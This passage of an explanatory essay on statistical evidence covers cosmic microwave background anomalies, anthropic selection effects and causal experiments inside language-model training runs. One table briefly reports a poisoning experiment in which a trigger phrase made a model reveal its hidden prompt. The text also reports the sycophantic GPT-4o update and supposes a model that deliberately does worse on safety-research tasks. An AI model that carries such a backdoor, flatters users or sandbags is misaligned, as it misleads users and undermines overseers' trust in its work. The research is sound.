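A low p-value also does not show that another theory would do better. We need a likelihood ratio to show that. Bunn reports that the alignment of the quadrupole and octopole only very slightly favoured some theories with a preferred direction. Banday, Gimeno-Amo and colleagues (2025), in *LiteBIRD Science Goals and Forecasts. E-mode Anomalies*, note that no theory of the early universe explains all the temperature anomalies. Chance remains a plausible explanation, and the four anomalies are best treated as hypotheses to test on other data.

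### Testing the anomalies on unused data

Particle physicists who see a 3σ effect can record more collisions, and many such effects have disappeared when they did. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) lists splitting the data among the remedies, using one part to suggest a hypothesis and another to test it. Splitting hardly works for the quadrupole, which has only five amplitudes. Cosmologists instead need a different kind of measurement of the same universe, and must choose the test before looking at the new data. Scott writes that if a natural explanation of an anomaly made a clear prediction for such data, a 3σ confirmation really would mean 99.7% confidence.

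The most obvious source of further data is polarization, the direction in which the light waves vibrate. One polarization pattern, the E-mode, comes from the same early variations in density as the temperature but carries largely independent information. In Banday and colleagues' simulations, E-modes looked much the same whether or not the temperature map had our sky's odd features. Finding the same oddities in the E-modes would therefore be new evidence against the standard model.

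So far they have not. *Exploring Statistical Isotropy in Planck Data Release 4* (Gimeno-Amo, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) divided the variations into 66 ranges of size and found the direction in which each was strongest. In an isotropic universe, these directions should be scattered at random. In the temperature map, they were more closely clustered than in 99% of simulated skies, over a wide range of scales. The polarization E-modes showed no significant clustering. An earlier Planck analysis had already found the clustering in temperature, so only the polarization result came from a new kind of data.

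Gimeno-Amo and colleagues also checked whether the model's five parameters varied across the sky. One of them, the strength of the early variations, differed between opposite directions by an amount that only 5 of 600 simulations (0.8%) matched. But with five independent parameters, the chance of at least one such result is about 4%.

Planck's polarization measurements are too noisy on the largest scales to settle the question. Dou and Zhao (2026), in *Forecasts of CMB E-mode anomalies for AliCPT-1*, estimate that AliCPT, a telescope in the northern hemisphere, combined with the Simons Observatory, would probably detect a 7% variation in E-mode strength from one side of the sky to the other at 99% confidence.

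LiteBIRD, a Japanese-led satellite due for launch in the 2030s, could test whether the Cold Spot is a chance fluctuation. If it is, it should have a faint polarization pattern of predictable strength around it. Banday and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, LiteBIRD would detect this pattern 97.5% of the time if the spot is a fluctuation and 0.8% of the time if there is no related pattern. Detecting it would give a likelihood ratio of about 120 in favour of chance, and failing to detect it would give about 40 against. This is close to what process tracers call a doubly decisive test, though dust and other contamination could weaken the real test.

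Failing to find the other anomalies in polarization would be less informative. Bunn explains that most large-angle polarization arose much later, when light scattered off gas that the first stars had heated, so it reflects smaller structures than the temperature does. A real departure from isotropy on the largest scales might leave no sign there.

Surveys of galaxies avoid some of these difficulties. *Constraining Primordial Power Asymmetry from Galaxy Clustering and Peculiar Velocity Information* (2026) describes how the positions and motions of galaxies could reveal whether the early variations were stronger on one side of the universe. These measurements have different sources of error from those of the microwave background. Observing enough distant galaxy clusters could also tell cosmologists about other parts of the early universe, which is probably the closest they will get to observing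 a second sky. Hot gas in a cluster scatters the background light, and the polarization of the scattered light depends on the quadrupole as seen from the cluster.

### A prediction from 1984

The sun's motion makes the microwave background slightly warmer in the direction of travel, which implies a speed of about 370 km/s. In 1984 George Ellis and John Baldwin pointed out that the same motion should make distant radio sources appear brighter and more crowded ahead of us. If counts vary with direction as 1 + D cos θ, they predicted

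D = [2 + x(1 + α)]v/c,

where *v* is our speed, *c* the speed of light, *x* a measure of how quickly the number of sources rises towards fainter ones, and α a measure of how their brightness changes with frequency. With x = 1 and α = 0.75, *D* is about 0.5%. Detecting so small an effect takes hundreds of thousands of sources, and large enough catalogues did not exist for many years.

*Testing the cosmological principle with quasars* (2026) reports that a 2021 study of quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, found an effect more than twice as large as predicted, with a significance of 4.9σ. The prediction was decades old, so the look-elsewhere effect is much less of a concern than for the anomalies in the microwave background.

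The result could still be wrong for other reasons. *The CatWISE2020 Quasar dipole* (2025) argues that quasar clustering and the masked parts of the sky distort the measurement. With both sources of error included, the result might agree with the predicted motion. *Clustering properties of the CatWISE2020 quasar catalogue* (2025) argues instead that the excess is statistically secure, citing a 4.8σ result from radio sources, which have almost entirely different measurement errors. *The kinematic cosmic dipole beyond Ellis and Baldwin* (2026) found that the excess remains without one of the formula's simplifying assumptions.

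A newer method may help resolve the dispute. Our motion slightly shifts the apparent positions of quasars, so researchers can estimate our speed from these shifts rather than from the number of quasars in each direction. An uneven distribution of nearby quasars would affect this estimate much less.

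## When the case was observed only because it turned out a certain way

Some cases would have gone unobserved if they had turned out differently. A planet on which life never began has no geologists to study it, and a company may never mention a project it abandoned. The resulting distortion is called a selection effect. Cosmologists chose many of their statistics after seeing the sky, but that is a different problem, because they would have had a sky to study whatever its pattern.

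The usual remedy is to condition on everything needed for the case to be observed, and then compare hypotheses. For any hypothesis *H*, the probability of the evidence has two factors:

P(observed and data | H) = P(observed | H) × P(data | observed, H).

Conditioning keeps only the second factor. Most disputes about selection effects are over whether it is right to ignore the first.

### The firing squad and the casino

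The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. They all fire and all miss, and the prisoner suspects that they missed on purpose. But if he is alive, the shots must have missed, whether or not anyone planned it. Once he conditions on his survival, the likelihood ratio between a plan and chance is 1, so it can seem that he has learned nothing from the misses.

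Suppose the chance that all fifty would miss by accident was one in a billion, and the odds of a plot before the shooting were 1 to a million. Bayes' rule then gives odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a plot. If the prisoner instead treats his survival as background, his starting odds must take it into account, so they are already 1,000 to 1. He goes wrong only if he leaves his survival out of both the starting odds and the likelihood ratio.

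The philosopher Ian Hacking described the inverse gambler's fallacy, in which a gambler walks into a casino, sees someone roll a double six and concludes that the dice have been rolling all night. The double six is no evidence of this. Its probability is 1/36 however many rolls came before it, so the likelihood ratio is 1. But suppose a doorkeeper had kept the gambler outside until the first double six. The chance of being called in would be 1/36 if the casino rolled the dice only once and 94% if it rolled them up to 100 times, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 34 in favour of many rolls.

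Hacking (1987) raised the problem about the universe in *The inverse gambler's fallacy*. Several physical constants seem to have values that permit life, and slightly different values would have ruled it out. Some physicists and philosophers infer that there are many universes with different constants. As Goff explains in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Hacking and Roger White objected that this repeats the gambler's mistake, while Leslie and Darren Bradley are among those who accept the inference. The objectors take the evidence to be that this particular universe permits life, and the existence of other universes would not make that more likely. The inference works better if we were like the gambler outside the door and would have found ourselves in whichever universe permitted life, but nobody knows how to test whether we were.

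### The early start of life on Earth

Life seems to have begun within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, which suggests that it starts easily. But observers may take billions of years to evolve. If so, they will usually find that life started early on their own planet, even if it starts late or never on most habitable planets.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much the early start is worth. Let λ be the average number of times life would begin in a billion years. Suppose life began within a time *a*, and had to begin within a longer time *b* to leave enough time for observers. The probability of the early start, given that there are observers, is

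(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb)).

This probability is close to 1 if life starts easily and close to a/b if it hardly ever starts. The likelihood ratio in favour of an easy start is therefore at most about b/a. For plausible dates, Spiegel and Turner estimate this ratio at 1.1 to 15.

With so little evidence, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Spiegel and Turner preferred one that gives equal weight to each power of ten. When they let λ range from 0.001 to 1,000, the chance that it was below 1 fell from 50% to about 12% under their optimistic dates. If the range starts at 10⁻²², which corresponds to roughly one origin of life in the observable universe, the same data still leave a more than one-in-three chance that λ is below 1. Two other priors gave opposite answers, which the data hardly changed.

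Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, compared only two possibilities, that life starts quickly and that it starts very slowly, and treated the rate at which intelligence evolves as unknown. The evidence for a quick start is weakest if intelligence evolves very slowly, in which case the likelihood ratio has a simple form.

Let *T* be the total time for which the Earth can support intelligent life. If life and intelligence are both slow but both arise within *T*, every pair of waiting times that fits into *T* is equally likely. On a graph with one waiting time on each axis, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2. The geological record narrows each waiting time to a range of length *a*, which gives a square of area a². The probability of the record is therefore 2a²/T². If life starts quickly, only the wait for intelligence is uncertain,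 and the probability is a/T. Dividing the second by the first gives

T/(2a).

Kipping took *T* to be 5.3 billion years, which assumes that plants will die out about 0.9 billion years from now. He found a ratio of 2.8 in favour of a quick start from undisputed microfossils, and 8.7 from more controversial traces of carbon. He also found odds of 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun.

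Other researchers have since estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, only 200 million years after the Earth had oceans. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates that this date raises the ratio to 13, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 18. A ratio above 10 conventionally counts as strong evidence. Kipping cautions that the new date may turn out to be wrong, and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

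The ratio of 13 is a minimum only within Kipping's model, where intelligence could evolve soon after life begins. If observers always need at least *m* billion years to evolve, the formula becomes (T − m)/(2a). The table shows how this delay weakens the evidence when life starts within 0.2 billion years.

| Minimum time for observers to evolve | Spiegel and Turner's maximum ratio | Kipping's ratio with the minimum added |
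|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 13 |
| 1 billion years | 15 | 11 |
| 2 billion years | 10 | 8 |
| 3 billion years | 5 | 6 |
| 3.5 billion years | 2.5 | 4 |

The columns differ partly because Spiegel and Turner require observers to exist by now, whereas Kipping allows them to appear at any time until the plants die out. Even with a ratio of 13 in favour of a quick start, a chemist who initially thought a slow start 1,000 times as likely would still favour the slow start by 77 to 1.

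Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) show in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that rival formulas in this debate are compatible, because they differ only in what they treat as known. Their own formula includes the probability that observers exist anywhere. With a million habitable planets, this factor counts heavily against life being rare only if each planet's chance of producing life is below about one in a million. They conclude that life's early start on Earth does not rule out life being rare.

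They reject another approach, which asks how probable it is that somebody with exactly our memories exists somewhere. More inhabited planets would give such a person more chances to exist. In one of their examples, this reasoning makes a person 99.9% sure, merely from existing, that life begins on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

Spiegel and Turner point out that finding life that began independently, on Mars for example, would be much stronger evidence, because our existence required life on our own planet but not on a second one. If λ were 0.001, the chance of life starting on Mars within half a billion years would be only 1 in 2,000.

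### Whether evolution needed improbable steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter used our late arrival to argue that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years. Carter knew of no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two times were about equal. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, most planets never produce observers, and those that do are likely to produce them fairly late.

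Carter attributed the long wait to a few "hard steps", each unlikely to happen in the time available. If *n* hard steps all happen within a time *T*, the probability that they are complete by time *t* is (t/T)^n, so on average the last one happens after n/(n+1) of the time. Carter suggested one or two steps. But the Earth will probably become uninhabitable long before the Sun dies, so humans appeared after about 70–80% of the available time, which fits more steps than that.

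*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The average gap between them is 0.84 billion years, close to the model's prediction of T/(n+1), which is 0.88 billion years for n = 5 steps in T = 5.3 billion years.

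Mills and colleagues propose that none of the steps was hard. In their account, the Earth was at first unsuitable for complex cells and animals, and each step became possible only when the environment changed. An event may also have happened only once for reasons other than improbability. For example, the first success of an innovation may have shut out later ones. They do not claim to have disproved Carter's model. Both explanations predict a late arrival, so its timing cannot distinguish between them. Evidence that each step followed soon after the environment allowed it would favour their proposal.

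The alternative also affects what we can infer from life's early start. If life had to change the environment for billions of years before observers could appear, its early start is weaker evidence, as the table shows. If geology alone set the schedule, life could have started later without delaying our appearance, so its early start is less likely to be a selection effect.

### The anthropic shadow

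Survivors may also find too few catastrophes in their past. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gives the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and kills all observers 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 such histories, 500 have no eruption, 450 end in extinction, and 50 have an eruption with survivors. Survivors therefore find an eruption in 50 of 550 histories, or about 9%, which understates the true probability by a factor of 5.5.

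Ćirković and colleagues use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody survives to observe. They conclude that historical records lead us to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that might leave no observers, and that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for catastrophes that nobody could survive.

The 9% is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not justify multiplying an observed frequency by 5.5. The calculation predicts the record from a known risk, whereas investigators want to infer the risk from the record. Suppose life has survived 11 periods, with an eruption in only one of them. The table compares an eruption risk of 1/2 per period with a risk of 1/11, assuming eruptions are still 90% fatal.

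| Evidence | Probability if the risk is 1/2 | Probability if the risk is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 in favour of 1/11 |
| There was one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

If we take survival as given, the single eruption suggests a higher risk than the record shows. But survival is much stronger evidence of a low risk. Together they support an estimate of 1/11, the observed frequency.

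Thomas's argument requires that once we know how many eruptions there were, our survival is no further evidence of how likely they are. He compares this to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks at heads. Once we have counted the heads, the dog's silence is no further evidence of the coin's bias. The mathematics is sound because the chance of surviving one eruption is 10% however likely eruptions are. The argument could fail if frequency and deadliness were connected, for instance if places with frequent eruptions tended to have milder ones. Ćirković and colleagues give a more general formula that treats frequency and deadliness as unknown and unrelated. The frequency part of it is the same as for an ordinary coin.

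The argument also requires that an investigator's ability to have observed a fatal eruption makes no difference. Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who has followed the Earth's history and would have seen a fatal eruption if one had happened. She can clearly count the Earth's survival as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about eruptions and survivors. He and Jill differ only in who they are, which seems to have no bearing on volcanoes, so it seems he can count it too. This is persuasive as long as Jill did not choose to follow the Earth because it had survivors.

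The most disputable premise is that we can ignore how eruptions affect the number of observers. Thomas holds that people should match their expectations to known chances, however a coin toss or an eruption affects the population. Brewer and colleagues instead treat each observer as a random draw from all who exist. They do not discuss the shadow, but if there were vast numbers of planets with the same risk, and observers appeared only after the eleventh period, some observers would exist at either level of risk. Their approach would then leave out almost all of the 281. The remaining ratio would favour 1/2 by 3.9 to 1, and the correction would be right.

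The choice can matter a great deal. Thomas discusses a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall of humans' natural extinction risk. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which favours a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million over 1 in 14,000 by a factor of about a million. If humans needed all that time to become able to study their past, conditioning on that ability would reduce the factor to 1. Thomas keeps the factor of a million because the long survival is evidence.

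For some risks, investigators can avoid the dispute by using evidence that does not depend on our survival. For example, astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. The Moon's craters are another possible record, but Ćirković and colleagues note that the craters are hard to date and that most of the large ones come from an unusually violent early period.

### Unreported failures

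People can also create selection effects by discarding failures. In another of Thomas's examples, David looks for ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would probably have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for it.

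The same problem arises when a developer publishes one successful training run. Suppose each attempt is independent, and we want to know whether the recipe succeeds half the time or one time in ten. The published run's value as evidence depends on what happened to the other attempts.

| What we know about the attempts | Likelihood ratio in favour of the higher success rate |
|---|---|
| The first run succeeded | 5 |
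| The developer would have tried up to ten times | 1.5 |
| The developer would have continued until a run succeeded | 1 |
| Nine runs failed before one succeeded | 0.025 |

In the last row, the published success favors the lower rate by about 40 to 1. Readers who see only the successful run cannot tell which row applies.

To repair the inference, developers would have to record every run when it starts, before anyone knows how it will turn out. They would also have to record when and why they stopped each run, what they counted as success, and how they chose which runs to publish. A complete count of successes and failures is enough to estimate the success rate. To learn why some runs succeed, investigators also need the settings and measurements from the failures, because a feature shared by every successful run may be just as common among the failed ones.

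## Experiments and causal tracing inside one training run

A developer who trains a model only once has no success rate to report, but one run can still contain experiments. The developer randomly chooses which documents, facts or other small units to include in the training data, then compares how the trained model handles the included units with how it handles those left out.

### Random insertions

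Suppose a developer writes 200 short texts, each about a different invented fact, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. Exactly 100 happen to be included. The finished model correctly answers questions about 40 of the included facts and 2 of the excluded ones. The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28 to 48. The coin tosses ensure that the included facts were not systematically easier to learn. Carryover between treatment periods is not a problem either, since nothing has to be unlearned.

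If the model correctly answers a question about a single included fact, the formula used for Ann's aspirin gives a probability of at least 1 − 2/40, or 95%, that including the text made the difference. But all 200 facts share the same weights, so the interval does not show how much the result would vary with another seed.

### Ten experiments at once

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained a model with 1.5 billion weights from the OLMo 2 family, whose data and code are public, on 210 billion tokens (fragments of text). They repeated this with three other model sizes, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. Together, the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. Five of them repeated earlier studies that had each used separate runs, and all five gave results similar to the originals.

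| Experiment | What went into the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Answers to test questions | Scores were inflated by about 1 point after 4 repetitions and 19 points after 144 |
| Memorisation | Marker strings of different kinds | The model memorised strings of rare tokens most easily |
| Poisoning | A trigger phrase linked to unwanted behaviour | The trigger made the model reveal much more of its hidden prompt |
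| Verbatim completion | Material close to certain passages, but never the exact passages | The model completed 74.4% of the passages word for word |
| Forgetting | Particular batches of text, which the researchers tracked | The model predicted a batch much better just after seeing it, then lost much of the gain |

Some of the other experiments relied on a second run. To test whether a few mathematics problems help a model to reason, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with such problems and compared the result with the original OLMo model. The new model did much better, even on problems with slightly more steps than any it had seen. They could afford this comparison only because OLMo's developers had already paid for the original, nearly identical run and published it.

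In another experiment, software checked every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned some invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the training data. By the end, the model could answer 25% of the questions about them. This shows that a developer can steer what a model learns, but it is poor evidence of how many repetitions a fact needs, because the number of repetitions depended on how the learning was going, much as a therapist might start treatment after a patient's bad week.

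Running several experiments in one training run is valid only if they do not affect one another. To test whether their ten experiments did, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a saved checkpoint on text that included data from one experiment at a high concentration, about 1% of the text, and then measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each experiment and finally inserted the data from all ten together. To check that the method could detect interactions, they also applied it to standard language model tests, where training on the answers to an easy science test raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 points. They found no significant interactions among the ten experiments.

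The test was unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim completion, and it has more general limits. It covers only about a dozen of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of ten experiments. Brief training from a late checkpoint could also miss an interaction that builds up over a whole run. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour or when one experiment changes a large part of the data.

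The experiments did little harm to the model overall. On 10,000 questions unrelated to them, it scored 55.15%, against 55.51% for the original.

### Auditing privacy in one run

Privacy researchers had already used random insertions to test a guarantee called differential privacy. A training method satisfies it if adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means the model can reveal less about any one person. A proof gives an upper limit on ε, but that limit may be higher than necessary, or the software may contain a mistake. An audit therefore looks for a lower limit by trying to detect whose data was used in training. If the lower limit is above the upper one, something is wrong. Audits used to need hundreds of training runs, some with one person's data and some without it.

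Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to do a privacy audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many marker examples, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example by how much the model's loss on it has fallen. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

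If δ is zero, differential privacy limits the chance of a correct guess to

p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1).

The chance of at least *k* correct guesses out of *r* is then no greater than the chance of at least *k* heads in *r* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. Suppose an auditor gets 85 of 100 guesses right. If ε were 1, *p* would be 0.73, and the chance of 85 or more correct guesses would be at most about 0.4%. The auditor can reject every value of ε below about 1.26 with 95% confidence.

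Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, using 5,000 canaries and all 50,000 training images. The auditor could see the weights at every step and insert artificial training signals.

| Upper limit on ε from the proof | Highest guessing accuracy it allows, if δ is zero | Lower limit on ε from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

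The true ε could be anywhere between the two limits. Steinke and colleagues also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, and they acknowledge that this makes the real confidence lower than 95%. An auditor can avoid this small look-elsewhere effect by choosing the number of guesses on separate data.

The canaries all affect the same weights, so their effects are not independent. Earlier researchers who tested many examples in one run had assumed independence. Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit on correct guesses holds without this assumption, because the coin tosses are independent and the guarantee applies to each canary. Interference between canaries can therefore hide a leak of private data, but it cannot raise the risk of a false alarm above its usual level.

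*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) gives an extreme example of what a one-run audit can miss. Suppose a program takes a list of ones and zeros and reveals only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last, so the program gives no privacy. But an auditor who has randomised every entry knows none of them and can only guess. According to the paper, a one-run audit can also miss a program that exposes only a few people, or one that exposes everyone but only rarely, since a single run will probably not be one of the bad ones.

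Auditors also do worse when they can see only the finished model. Steinke and colleagues found that using too many canaries in this setting could weaken the audit, perhaps because the model could not memorise them all. *UniAud* (2025) warns that such audits may understate the real risk and proposes a stronger method.

Some examples are easier to predict than others even if the model never saw them, so a raw score can mislead an auditor who is guessing which canaries were in the training data. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) addresses this by adjusting the guesses to each example. It also describes a variant in which the auditor adds one canary from each small set to the data and later guesses which one it was. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that are easy to detect but interfere less with one another.

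### Comparisons without random assignment

Most models are trained without planned experiments, but some features of ordinary training are close to random. Pietro Lesci and colleagues have used two of these features, with methods from economics.

The first concerns memorisation. A model usually predicts a passage better after training on it, but it was getting better at predicting text in general at the same time. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, subtract the general improvement by using passages held out of the training data:

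memorisation = (change for trained passages) − (change for held-out passages).

Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −3.0 to −2.6 for a batch of passages when the model trains on it, and from −3.1 to −2.8 for held-out passages over the same steps. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of training on the batch as 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. It assumes parallel trends, meaning both groups would have improved by the same amount without training on the batch, though they need not be equally easy to predict. It also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it.

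Lesci and colleagues applied it to Pythia, a family of eight public models with saved checkpoints. They tracked about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones across 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had lost much of what they memorised early, and memorisation was strongest for the last passages. A developer who has to use sensitive text could therefore put it near the beginning of training.

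Some researchers estimate memorisation by training many models, some with a passage and some without it, and averaging the results. This shows what models of that design tend to memorise across training runs. Difference-in-differences estimates what one particular model memorised, but only as an average over passages.

The second study concerns the word pieces that a model reads. Before training, software called a tokeniser builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining common fragments until it reaches a chosen size, such as 32,000 pieces. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model reads it as one piece. Otherwise, it might read it as "he" and "llo". In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) asked how much this affects the probability that a model gives to the word.

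The list favours common pieces, so comparing all the pieces on it with all the others would be misleading. But the 31,990th and 32,010th pieces are much alike, and only an arbitrary cutoff separates them. The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity, fitting a line to the results on each side of the cutoff and measuring the jump between the lines at that point. The method assumes continuity, meaning that the results would have changed smoothly there without the cutoff.

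In a model with 57 million weights, being on the list raised the log-probability of the characters by 2.88, making them about 17 times as likely. In a model with 850 million weights, it made them about 2.7 times as likely. The estimate was unstable when the researchers used fewer than 500 pieces around the cutoff, but became stable with at least 1,000 on each side. It strictly applies only to pieces near the cutoff. The method also requires knowing which pieces would have come next on the list. Developers seldom publish this, so the researchers had to train their own models.

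### What a single run cannot compare

König and colleagues regard interference as a central and rarely discussed threat to all these designs. In the example of the invented facts, suppose the model would have answered no questions correctly without any of the texts, and got two of the excluded facts right only because it had learned from the included texts what such facts tend to look like. Including the texts then raised the score on the included facts by 40 points, but comparing them with the excluded facts gives an estimate of 38. The facts may also compete for room in the weights, in which case the model might have learned a fact inserted alone more than 40% of the time. Interference can therefore make the estimate too low or too high, depending on what the developer wants to know.

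The quasi-experiments are also limited because they give only average effects. As in the statin trial, a small average could come from a large effect on a few passages and none on the rest. That possibility would matter a great deal to an author who wanted to know whether the model had memorised a particular book.

Another of König and colleagues' conditions for a causal comparison is positivity, which requires every treatment being compared to occur somewhere in the data. A choice that applies to the whole run cannot meet this condition. Every document in a run passes through the same architecture, and every answer in a round of training with rewards may be scored by the same rule, so there is no untreated group. We cannot learn from even millions of documents what a different architecture would have done. Changing the reward halfway through would allow a before-and-after comparison, but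 it would rest on a single change, and the model would also be changing for other reasons.

The outcome must also be one that can be measured separately for each unit. A developer could leave a random half of the chess games out of training and find that the model is better at continuing the games it saw. But overall chess skill is a property of the whole model, so this experiment would not show whether the chess games caused it.

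### Influence functions

If nobody planned an experiment, investigators can still try to work backwards from a finished model to the documents responsible for its behaviour. Influence functions estimate how the model would change if the developer removed one document and trained it again, without doing the retraining. The effect of a training document *z* on the loss for a test sentence *z′* is proportional to

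∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L, the gradient, measures how the loss on a text changes as each weight changes, and *H* measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. A document has a large influence if removing it would shift the weights in a way that substantially changes the loss on the test sentence.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which is its prediction for every example, and trains on ten numbers with an average of 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is 5. One of the ten numbers is 14. Its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9 and the curvature is 1, so removing it is estimated to shift the weight by −9/10, to 4.1. Retraining without it gives the average of the other nine numbers, which is 4.0.

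The standard derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, that it curves upwards in every direction there, and that training has reached it. Language models usually violate all three assumptions. The first is stricter than necessary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) points out that influence functions can predict how one low point among many would shift, but they cannot predict whether retraining would end up at a different one. If the loss is flat in some directions, *H* has no inverse, and the usual remedy of adding artificial curvature changes what the formula estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets influence as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a prediction of retraining without it.

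Even a perfect estimate of the effect of removing one document could mislead. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would keep the model from learning it. The effect of one document among billions can also easily be smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions against real retraining in *Under the Influence*. They chose a feature of language, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", or a fact, such as the capital of Poland. They trained one model on all the texts and another without those that contained the feature or fact, to check that the first model had learned it from them. Then they checked whether three versions of influence functions ranked those texts as influential. The models were small and trained on between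 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

The highest-ranked texts were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature itself, and the results varied with the feature, the size of the model and the version of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. This low rate need not be an error, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. When other researchers removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, the model still learned the construction from related ones. A high score is therefore a good reason to examine a document, but investigators need to retrain without it, and preferably without similar documents, before concluding that it caused the behaviour.

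### Explaining a model's bad behaviour

Developers face the same problem when a finished model behaves badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. This is plausible, since people often like to hear that they are right, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model with each change removed.

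Investigators can sometimes learn a lot about a behaviour without finding out where it came from. Suppose a developer suspects that a model does worse work on tasks described as safety research. Investigators can establish whether the description affects the work by giving the finished model the same task many times under different descriptions.

They cannot vary the training in the same way. If saved checkpoints showed that the problem grew while the model was training with rewards, that stage would be a plausible cause but not a confirmed one, as when an explanation passes a hoop test. To test whether a particular reward or set of tasks was responsible, the developer would have to repeat at least that stage from a checkpoint, with and without the suspected part.

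## Smaller and repeated runs as evidence about one large run

Repeating even one stage of the largest training runs is expensive, so most of what developers know about such a run before it starts comes from smaller ones. They can repeat a small run with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance, or train models of increasing size and extrapolate the trend to the large run. Researchers who cannot afford either can compare models that others have already trained.

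### Repeating a run with a new seed

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added 45 runs to the Pythia family, giving ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 used the same collection of text, but with different starting weights and the text in a different order. Models of the same size usually had similar test scores, but gave different answers to many of the questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same size typically scored about 0.5.

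In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss suddenly spiked during training and the scores dropped. None of the 40 smaller runs failed this way. If all 50 runs had been equally likely to fail, the chance of both failures occurring at the largest size would be (10 × 9)/(50 × 49), or about 4%. This is modest evidence that larger models in this family fail more often.

The final loss usually varies little between repeated runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million weights five times and found a standard deviation of 0.008. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data produced almost as much variation as changing both.

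Test scores can vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights using eight seeds, and accuracy on many standard tests differed greatly from seed to seed. Averages over several tests can be steadier. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* (2026), three runs with 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. A preliminary round of training on artificial data raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the scores.

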